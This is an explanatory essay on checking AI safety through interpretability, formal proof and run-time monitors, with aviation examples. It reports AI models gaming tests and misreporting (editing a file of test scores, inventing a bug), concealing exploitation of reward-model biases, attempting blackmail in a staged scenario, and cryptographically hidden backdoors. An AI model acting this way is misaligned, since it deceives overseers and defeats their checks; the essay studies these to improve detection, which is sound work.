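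The last step distinguishes a real mechanism from a plausible story, but only for one answer. The model may reach "Austin" in another way when someone words the question differently. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If prescriptions were no harder to trace than those prompts, the pharmacy's engineers could expect to learn the cause of about one error in four.

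### Reading unspoken words

Gurnee and colleagues introduced a cheaper method in July 2026, which they call the Jacobian lens. For every word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later in the text. A small change to the activations *h*ₗ at layer *l* alters the activations at the last layer, and the matrix of those rates of change is a Jacobian. The researchers average it over positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts:

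*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ

To read an activation, they multiply it by *J*ₗ and apply the model's usual last step, which turns activations into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a test in which a model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens found "spider" partway through the model's processing, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, which shows that it was using the pattern to work out its answer.

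Another experiment shows that a real mechanism can explain only part of a model's behaviour. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the patterns that the lens reads. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The passage's language affected the model's behaviour by at least two routes, and the researchers had changed only one. A developer who used the lens to find and remove a harmful concept might likewise miss another route by which that concept affects the model's behaviour.

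The patterns that the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the researchers suppressed the most active patterns, the model could still write grammatically and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. It therefore makes sense to use the lens to look for plans that take several steps to work out, but it is poorly suited to finding habits.

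### Audits of planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary model, so researchers cannot say what share of them a method finds. They can instead plant a fault in a model and see whether other researchers find it.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether teams could discover a language model's hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained a model to treat reward models as having certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or for advice to buy bottled water. The model also learned to exploit those biases and to conceal that it was doing so. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the experiment compared access to the model's behaviour alone with access to its internals.

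Amodei reports that several teams succeeded and that some used interpretability tools productively. This is evidence that the tools can help people find a mechanism, but not that those teams would have failed without them. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, and could stop once they had found it. A developer checking a model before release doesn't know whether there is a fault to find, or when to stop looking after finding one.

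Gurnee and colleagues later applied the lens to the same model. Even on unrelated questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25. They never appeared there for a comparison model without the hidden objective. Neither word appeared when the researchers applied an older method, the logit lens, to the model with the hidden objective. But the researchers already knew the objective and counted those two words. Someone who didn't know it would have seen them in a list with "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might easily have overlooked them.

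Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. It first learned ways to cheat from invented documents, then practised on coding problems, where its cheating spread into other bad behaviour. Further safety training made it behave well in ordinary chat but not when it worked as a coding agent. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, including one for a program that checks credit card numbers, and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the lens's readings. These words were common at every stage after the invented documents, including after the safety training, and almost absent from a clean version of the model.

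The signal was strongest when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I", and weaker over the first words of the model's own replies. They found no signal on requests unrelated to code.

Anthropic also used the lens on Claude Opus 4.6, a model it was preparing to release. In one session, the model failed to find a bug in some software and began inventing one instead. The word "panic" appeared in the lens at the point where it made this switch, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything that suggested deception. In another session, it edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system, and "manipulation" appeared as it wrote the false numbers. Auditors could already see from the transcripts that the model had misbehaved, but the lens gave them evidence that it had not simply made a mistake.

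The lens also gave the researchers another way to suppress a model's recognition of tests. In a staged scenario that tempts a model to blackmail an executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It refused in the other 93 per cent of runs, on ethical grounds according to the researchers.

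### The unexplained remainder

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these patterns would be enough to catch a misbehaving model. If training reinforced a harmful behaviour often enough, the behaviour might become automatic and bypass the patterns, as writing Spanish did. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in a document, shows up as two separate words. Some readings make no sense to the researchers. The lens finds almost nothing in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers don't know whether there is nothing to find there or the lens misses what is there.

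Developers might make a model easier to check by training it so that they know what to look for inside. Gurnee and colleagues tried something close to this by training a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They never trained it on how to do the task itself. The model still became less deceptive in uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. When the researchers suppressed 63 such words, the model's score on a deception test rose from 0.05 to 0.23, which undid only part of the improvement. They could therefore locate only part of the mechanism, even though they had produced the improvement deliberately. They suspect that the rest came from concepts missing from their list, or from changes that the lens doesn't detect.

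Explanations of much smaller pieces are incomplete too. One commenter on Nanda's post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* estimates that the best explanations cover 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of a model they set out to explain.

Another commenter suggests that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, so they wouldn't have to prove the rest harmless. This is a good answer in principle, because a mechanism that has been removed can't do harm. Someone replies that the understood part might still contain something unwanted. The exact values of its features could carry information not captured by their labels, and many pieces that make sense separately might combine in ways that nobody foresaw. The same person is more worried that nobody will reach 99.9 per cent.

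### Faults that cannot feasibly be found

Better tools for studying weights would not help with some models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a fault that no efficient method will detect. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

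More exactly, suppose that honest training would produce a classifier *h*, which answers +1 or −1. The dishonest firm produces another classifier, *h*′, and a key. Given any input *x*, the key lets the firm quickly compute a very similar input *x*′ for which

*h*′(*x*′) = −*h*′(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no program that runs in a reasonable time can tell *h*′ from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. A reasonable time here is one that grows no faster than some power of the model's size.

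The paper has two main results, which differ in what the bank can see:

| What the bank can examine | Which models the proof covers | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Any classifier | Nobody can forge the digital signatures used in cryptography |
| The full model, including its weights, and the training data | Two simple kinds of network with a random first layer | No efficient program can solve certain hard mathematical problems |

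If the bank can see only the model's answers, it has no feasible way to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, so millions of tests would almost certainly miss the backdoor. But the proof doesn't cover a bank that can inspect the weights, and such a bank might find the backdoor there. The proof is therefore a good argument for giving auditors the weights.

The other result is a more serious problem for interpretability. The firm uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method requires. The bank can inspect everything, including those numbers, and still cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. For one kind of neural network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For the other, it assumes that a "planted clique",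 a group of points all linked to one another and hidden in a random network of points, is hard to find.

Neither kind of network is a modern language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the stronger result extends to other popular training methods. The theorem also concerns faults that someone deliberately hides using cryptography. It doesn't show how hard it is to find faults that arise in ordinary training, such as the pharmacy model's error with methotrexate.

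A developer who trains its own model and generates its own random numbers can rule out this attack. A customer could supply the random numbers and require proof that the firm followed the agreed method, although producing that proof takes much more computation than the training. This works less well if the customer is also paying for the firm's expertise and cannot specify the method. But the theorem rules out a tool that could inspect any finished network, from any source, and certify that nobody had planted a fault in it.

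### The dispute between Amodei and Nanda

Amodei hopes that interpretability will become something like an MRI scan for AI, highly likely to reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power and where its safeguards are weak. He argues that behaviour is poor evidence of honesty, and says that asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

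Nanda used to think interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but no longer does. He agrees that a deceptive model could fake its behaviour, but thinks people who favour interpretability for this reason judge it less strictly than testing. Researchers might find evidence of deception inside a model, but he sees no good way to prove that there is none. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he doubts that any current line of research will achieve it for systems far more intelligent than people. He is not very confident about this, because he is forecasting future research. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability probably dead.

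The July 2026 study supports some of what each of them believes. It gave Anthropic a way to detect concealed intentions in several models with few resources. Nanda reproduced the main findings outside Anthropic's own models, on the openly available Qwen 3.6 27B, for Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). He wants to use the lens when his team audits Google's Gemini models.

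But he expects it mainly to suggest ideas for auditors to check by other means. He predicts it will miss important things and raise many false alarms, and says basically no existing interpretability technique reliably flags everything important. With 2027 less than three months away, Anthropic has a useful new tool, but the study that introduced it doesn't claim the reliability Amodei was aiming for.

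The two men disagree less about what to do now. Nanda wants developers to use interpretability as one layer of defence among several, and thinks it adds value even if it misses a lot, provided it misses different things from the other layers. Suppose behavioural tests and inspection each miss one serious fault in ten. If their misses are independent, one fault in 100 escapes both, but if inspection misses half of the faults that the tests miss, one in 20 does.

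Tests and inspection may well miss the same faults, because people choose the inputs for both. The model that cheated on programming tasks behaved well in chat after its safety training, and the lens showed nothing on requests unrelated to code. An auditor who tried only ordinary conversation would have missed the fault with both methods.

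## Can a model's safety be proved mathematically?

Engineers can prove exact claims about small neural networks. For example, they can prove that a drone's collision-avoidance network will never issue a command to hold course when another aircraft is directly ahead. They can't yet prove anything comparable about a large language model. Two obstacles are the model's size and the lack of an exact definition of harmless text or harmless action. Some researchers therefore try to prove claims about the system around a model, or about the model's output.

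Proof is attractive because, unlike testing and inspection, it doesn't depend on which inputs people happen to try. If *f* is the network, *X* a set of inputs and *Y* the set of safe outputs, formal verification aims to show that

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*

If the proof is correct, no input in *X* can produce an unsafe output, including inputs that nobody has tested. This holds even if the model can tell a test from real use.

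### A proof small enough to do by hand

Suppose a tiny network receives two sensor readings, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units. Each applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is

*y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)

We want to prove that *y* is never more than 1. A tester could try a million pairs of readings without finding a violation, but infinitely many pairs would remain untested.

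The quickest method is to work out the range of each unit separately. Since *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so *y* ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose for our purpose, because the two units can't both be positive at once.

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer:

- If *a* ≥ *b*, the first unit gives *a* − *b* and the second gives 0, so *y* = *a* − *b* ≤ 1.
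- If *a* < *b*, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives *b* − *a*, so *y* = *b* − *a* ≤ 1.

Every ReLU unit can be on or off, so each extra unit can double the number of cases that splitting produces. Thirty units allow about a billion combinations, and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many are impossible, like the case here in which both units are on, but a program may need a lot of computation to rule them out. Verifying such properties of neural networks is NP-hard, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

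Better tools put off splitting by using straight lines as bounds. For any *t* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*t*) is at most (*t* + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

*y* ≤ (*a* − *b* + 1)/2 + (*b* − *a* + 1)/2 = 1

The readings cancel, so one calculation proves the bound without splitting the problem into cases. In larger networks the lines fit less tightly, so tools have to combine them with splitting. A tool that uses only the lines is sound but incomplete, meaning that it never proves a false claim but may fail to prove a true one.

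### Collision avoidance for drones

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a case-splitting method on prototype neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier tools had only worked on networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. ACAS Xu used a table of more than 2 gigabytes to choose its advice, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Replacing the table with 45 networks could reduce this to less than 3 megabytes.

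Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, then scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. These are some of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
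| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| "Strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" after an earlier "weak left", with a large vertical gap | 1 | False | 11 hours |

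The method split far fewer cases than the theoretical maximum. The 110-hour proofs took about 1.5 million splits in total.

When a property is false, the tool supplies an input that violates it. The violation in the last row confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. But they accepted the 35 violations in the third row because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the specification was too strict in that case. People have to decide whether to respond to a violation by changing the network or the specification.

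The proofs also covered only the advice. To show that aircraft following it would stay apart, engineers would need to combine the proofs with a model of how aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left that step for later work.

### From 13,000 weights to billions

Tools have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks, but now allows only 116 seconds per property. The runner-up, which settled 3,108 problems, was built largely by an AI coding tool that two researchers used over two months.

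An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the competition has 138 million. The larger network classifies pictures, but the properties to be proved concern only small changes to particular pictures, in some cases to a single pixel. Proving them would not show that the network classifies every picture correctly.

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which is harder to verify. The competition's image-classifying transformers, which their designers deliberately kept small, have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about a million times as large.

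Work on language models themselves covers much smaller claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to show that findings about part of a model still hold when its input changes slightly. In the second layer of GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, the method certified 48 per cent of the cases tried when the permitted change was 0.001. This result applies to one layer near a few known inputs and does not establish what the whole model will write.

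The number of possible prompts adds to the difficulty. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that it grows exponentially with prompt length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten items. The proof about *a* and *b* could cover infinitely many readings at once because those readings formed a simple square. Nobody has a similarly simple description of all the ways to ask for a dangerous dose.

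Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may make them less accurate. On one standard set of small pictures, a network trained this way labelled 84 per cent correctly, and a leading tool could prove that 66 per cent would keep their correct labels under tiny changes. For a network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

A finished proof may still be wrong about the network people actually run. Verification usually treats numbers as exact, but computers round them, and the order of a calculation can affect the result. In a common number format, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) finds that common methods don't generally guarantee their results for deployed networks, and that a full guarantee would probably take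 too much computation. The tools can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that other programs can check.

### Proving a probability instead

A developer might settle for a proven limit on how often a model does something wrong. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a way to calculate such a limit, tried on five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, so a program can explore the most likely answers and add up their probabilities. If the safe answers found so far have a total probability of 90 per cent and the unsafe ones 1 per cent, the chance of an unsafe answer is between 1 and 10 per cent. Exploring more answers narrows the range.

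This range does not depend on chance, as an estimate from sampling does. But narrowing it to one in a million could require exploring an enormous number of unlikely answers, and the result would hold only for the prompt examined. The program also needs an exact rule for deciding which answers are unsafe.

### The missing specification

That rule would be a problem even if computers were fast enough to verify any network. For the pharmacy's language model, engineers could specify that the dose in the instructions must match the dose in the prescription. Harmlessness could not be specified in the same way, because advice such as "Stop taking these when you feel better" is reasonable for some medicines but could kill a patient on long-term steroids.

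In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) explain why it is hard to formalise the requirement that a model never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that a model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

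A simpler substitute can fail when a system optimises for it. If the pharmacy banned the phrase "once a day" for weekly drugs, the model could satisfy the rule by writing "every morning". Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be very accurate if the AI system plans well, because such a system is more likely to find gaps in it.

It can be easier to specify what a whole system should do than what each part should do. Nobody can define exactly which pictures contain a pedestrian, but engineers can specify that a car must not hit one. To prove that the car meets this requirement, they need a description of roads, cars and people as well as of the neural network.

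### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to build such descriptions into the proof. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a proven limit on the probability that it doesn't.

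Suppose a neural network sets the rate *r* at which a pump delivers a drug. A simple world model for the concentration *C* in the patient's blood is

d*C*/d*t* = *r*/*V* − *kC*

where *V* is the volume through which the drug spreads and *k* measures how fast the body removes it. The model assumes that *k* is at least *k*_min in every patient. The specification is that *C* must never exceed *C*_max. If the patient starts below that level, the verifier only has to show that the network always chooses a rate of at most *k*_min × *V* × *C*_max. At such a rate, once *C* reaches *C*_max,

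d*C*/d*t* ≤ (*k*_min − *k*) × *C*_max ≤ 0

so the concentration can't rise any further. With a volume of 20 litres, a minimum *k* of 0.1 per hour and a limit of 10 milligrams per litre, the highest safe rate is 20 milligrams an hour. Nobody needs to understand how the network chooses a rate, as long as the verifier can prove that it stays below 20.

But the guarantee depends on the world model being accurate. If a patient's kidneys are failing and *k* is really 0.05, a rate of 20 milligrams an hour will push the concentration towards 20 milligrams per litre, twice the limit, even though the proof contains no mistake.

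### Objections to the three parts

The world may be too complex to model accurately enough for a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens quickly as steps are added. With an error probability of one in 1,000 per step, the guaranteed probability falls to 37 per cent after 1,000 steps.

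They also argue that an AI system would need an accurate model of the world to carry out dangerous plans reliably, so accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan. People must also be able to check the model used in the proof, and an AI system's own model of the world may be as hard to understand as its weights.

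Their most persuasive reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An engineer who reads the pump's model can ask whether it accounts for patients with failing kidneys. For more complicated settings, developers would probably have to learn the model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is hopeful about this and cites work on learned models with measurable error. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, cautions that accurate predictions alone don't make such a model safe, since errors can also enter through observations, memory or planning.

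People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them, without predicting which one will occur. But the range is hard to choose. No label can be proved safe if the range includes a patient who would misread any label, but excluding that patient means the proof doesn't cover her.

On the specification, they reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need an exact statement of what the system should do. They expect AI to help by criticising drafts and finding cases where two versions conflict. They also cite narrow tasks for which people can already write useful specifications, such as preventing a DNA synthesiser from making certain pathogens. These examples are good uses of proof, but don't show that anyone can specify safe behaviour for a general-purpose assistant.

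The objection to the verifier is that proofs take too much expert work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of that work. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it. So far, this reply has held up better than the others.

### ARIA's change of plan

The British research agency ARIA has funded the largest test of these ideas described here, a programme that Dalrymple led at first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. One part of the programme was to build a language and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, and another was to fund a team to develop the machine learning that would use these tools.

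In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had cancelled the next phase of the programme's machine-learning part because commercial models were improving so fast that it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without its help. The programme put more effort into the tools instead.

Nora Ammann now directs the programme. In May 2026, ARIA updated its plans to concentrate on the tools and on cybersecurity. The programme still aims for guarantees on AI-produced code, control systems and models. Possible uses include energy grids and clinical trials. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are correct. Their targets include code on Android devices and software for containing AI agents.

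The move towards software makes sense because programs are much easier to specify than people or economies, but it leaves the hardest parts of the original proposal largely untested.

### An AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, is working with his nonprofit organisation, LawZero, on Scientist AI, a different kind of model that would predict and explain but have no goals of its own. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

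Bengio worries that ordinary training can give a model unintended goals, because it rewards the model for imitating people and achieving results. In July 2026 his team published a mathematical argument that a predictor trained instead to be honest would be safe, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

An earlier proposal of Bengio's, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe, shows how such a predictor might deal with uncertainty. Instead of choosing one theory *T* that fits the data *D*, it would give every theory a probability and average their predictions:

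P(harm | *D*) = sum over *T* of P(harm | *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

Suppose one theory predicts that a new drug combination is harmless and another predicts that it is fatal, and their probabilities are 95 and 5 per cent. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report no danger. Averaging the two predictions, weighted by their probabilities, gives a 5 per cent risk of death, enough for a doctor to avoid the combination. This average cannot be calculated exactly for realistic problems, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and the developers would have to show that the approximation was good enough.

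If the approach works, it would guarantee that the system doesn't shape its answers to serve a hidden goal, but not that the answers are correct or that people use them well. For example, a poisoner could use an honest prediction about a drug. A company that connected the predictor to software that chooses and carries out actions would need a separate argument that the combined system is safe.

### Outputs that come with a proof

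Developers can also leave the model opaque and require a proof for each output. This works best for computer programs. A person writes the specification, the model writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small, trusted checker accepts or rejects the proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) calls the usual arrangement "guess-and-check", because the checker rejects wrong guesses, however many the model makes.

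For example, the hospital could ask for a program that never sets a pump above the listed maximum for a drug. The model might write

rate = min(requested rate, listed maximum)

and prove the result from the fact that the smaller of two numbers can't exceed either of them. The guarantee would cover every request, even if the model was trying to deceive the hospital. The checker does have to reject proofs with gaps. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, uses a proof language called Lean and audits each proof for missing steps and unapproved assumptions. His certificates cover calculations around a language model, not the model itself.

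The proof guarantees only what the specification requires. If the table lists too high a maximum for a drug, the program will allow an overdose. A deceptive model could also write a program that limits the rate correctly but copies patients' records to an outsider, unless the specification forbids that or the program has no network access.

Sometimes an existing program can serve as most of the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating software from one programming language to another. The model has to prove that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. Nobody has to describe the intended behaviour from scratch, but the new program may keep any other mistakes in the old one.

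To use this approach, the pharmacy could have the model write a program that turns prescriptions into labels, instead of writing instructions for each patient. The model would also write a proof that the label always gives the prescribed drug, dose and frequency. The program could then never label a weekly methotrexate prescription as daily. The hospital would still need a pharmacist, or some other safeguard, for advice that nobody can specify exactly, such as when a patient should stop taking steroids.

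## Can a safe system be built around a model nobody can read?

Engineers can make some systems safe even when they contain a model nobody can read, by adding a simpler device that takes over when the model is about to cause harm. For this to work, engineers must be able to measure how close the danger is, the device must have time to act, and the system must have a safe state to move to. Aircraft and drug pumps often meet these conditions. General-purpose AI agents meet them only for some kinds of harm, and an agent may also work against the device meant to restrain it.

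### A monitor that takes over

Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. A complex controller runs the system most of the time. A simple monitor checks for one particular danger and hands control to a simple fallback if it detects that danger. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the fallback thoroughly, but they can treat the complex controller as a black box.

Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a device of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a pull-up began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the device takes the controls, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In 2016 a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the device pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

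The complex controller here is the pilot. The designers did not have to work out why a pilot might fly toward the ground, whether from blacking out or concentrating on a target. If a neural network were flying instead, a similar monitor could protect the aircraft even if nobody understood the network's weights.

The monitor's calculation is simple by comparison. Suppose an aircraft is diving towards flat ground at speed *v* and angle γ. It needs *t* seconds to roll upright, then curves upwards with acceleration *a*. The height it needs is

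*h* = *vt* sin γ + (*v*²/*a*)(1 − cos γ) + margin

An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, with a delay of 1.5 seconds and a pull-up acceleration of 39 metres per second squared (about four times gravity), loses 150 metres before it starts to pull up and about 137 metres while it does so. With a margin of 50 metres, the device has to act at a height of about 340 metres. If the device acted one second late, the aircraft would lose another 100 metres and hit the ground. Designers could choose a larger margin, but fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would soon switch off a device that kept interrupting them.

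Other systems meet the three conditions to different degrees:

| System | Measurable limit | Time to intervene | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter near the ground | Height needed to pull up | A second or two, enough for a computer | Climbing with wings level |
| Drug pump | Highest safe rate | Often hours, while the drug builds up | A capped rate and an alarm |
| Driverless car | Distance needed to stop | Often a second or less | Stopped, though not in the fast lane of a motorway |
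| Language model that gives medical advice | None that anyone can state exactly | Until the patient reads the advice | Advice held back until a pharmacist checks it |

A monitor also reduces how much engineers have to show about the model. Suppose a crash must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing the model alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure. If a monitor catches all but one in 10,000 of the model's dangerous moves, the model can make one such move every 100,000 hours, because 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹. Testers could support the model's figure with 300,000 simulated hours without a dangerous move, and the monitor's with 30,000 simulated dives that it handles correctly.

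Multiplying the failure probabilities of the network and the monitor is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network does. If both use the same altimeter and it reads too high, the network may fly the aircraft too low without triggering the monitor.

A monitor also protects only against the danger that engineers built it for. The terrain monitor won't prevent a collision with another aircraft, or with a new mast that isn't on the map. The aircraft has to approach the ground to land, so engineers need a different rule for landing.

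### How aviation authorities treat machine learning

So far, aviation authorities are willing to consider machine learning mainly for narrow jobs in which a mistake would do limited harm. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline*, traditional aviation design assurance cannot be relied on to ensure that such systems are safe.

DO-178C requires tests that run every statement in important aircraft software. But a neural network uses almost the same few instructions for every input, because it multiplies numbers by weights, adds the results and passes them to the next layer. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron takes some part in every calculation, so a single test can produce 100 per cent code coverage. One picture of a runway in sunshine would be enough, though it wouldn't show how the network behaves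 in fog.

Because that kind of coverage is too easy to be informative, testers could instead try to cover every combination of on and off units. But even the small drone networks in the previous section have far too many combinations to test.

EASA's answer is learning assurance. The developer must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the finished network performs well enough, including on new inputs and when its inputs are slightly disturbed. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three aircraft and equipment makers, describe roughly these steps:

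1. State what the network is for and the conditions in which it may operate.
2. Collect data that cover those conditions, check the labels, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
3. Train the network on the ground and freeze it, so that it doesn't learn in flight.
4. Measure its performance on independent data, and calculate how much worse it could be on new inputs.
5. Check that the network still behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer, which is usually much less powerful than the computers used in training.

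For the fourth step, statisticians have a simple bound. If testers draw *n* independent examples from the conditions of use, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is higher than the measured one by at most about

√(3/2*n*)

With 10,000 test examples, the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to a tenth of a point would take 1.5 million examples. If the model makes no errors on the test, the tighter bound of 3/*n* applies, where *n* is the number of examples. At these sample sizes, both bounds are far above one in a billion, and both assume that the test examples match real use.

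That makes the stated operating conditions very important. For a network that recommends a cruising altitude, they might include ranges for the aircraft's weight, the air temperature and the wind. A simple program can check that each number is within its range, and switch the network off if it isn't. But a lightly loaded aircraft in extreme cold with a strong tailwind might be within all three ranges and still be unlike anything in the training data. EASA gives developers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into evidence about a network, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

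Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, actually built the small neural network in the cruising altitude example, to replace a calculation that needed much more computing power. Because pilots can ignore its advice, the network is classed as level D, the level for software whose errors have only minor effects. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed in a formal paper how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. This shows that a developer can get a neural network approved without explaining its weights, but this network had a very simple job.

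### What the rules exclude

The FAA and EASA have taken different routes, and neither had a complete set of rules for machine learning by late 2026.

| Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA's AI concept paper, issue 2 | Guidance, published in March 2024 |
| EASA's rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Published in November 2025, still a proposal in September 2026 |
| EASA's AI concept paper, issue 3 | Draft, open for comments until 12 August 2026 |
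| FAA's AI roadmap | Strategy published in 2024, without detailed rules |
| ARP6983/ED-324, from SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that would apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, and that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system.

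The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* also requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects, starting with low-risk ones, and to write general rules later. At first it will approve only "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and not "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use.

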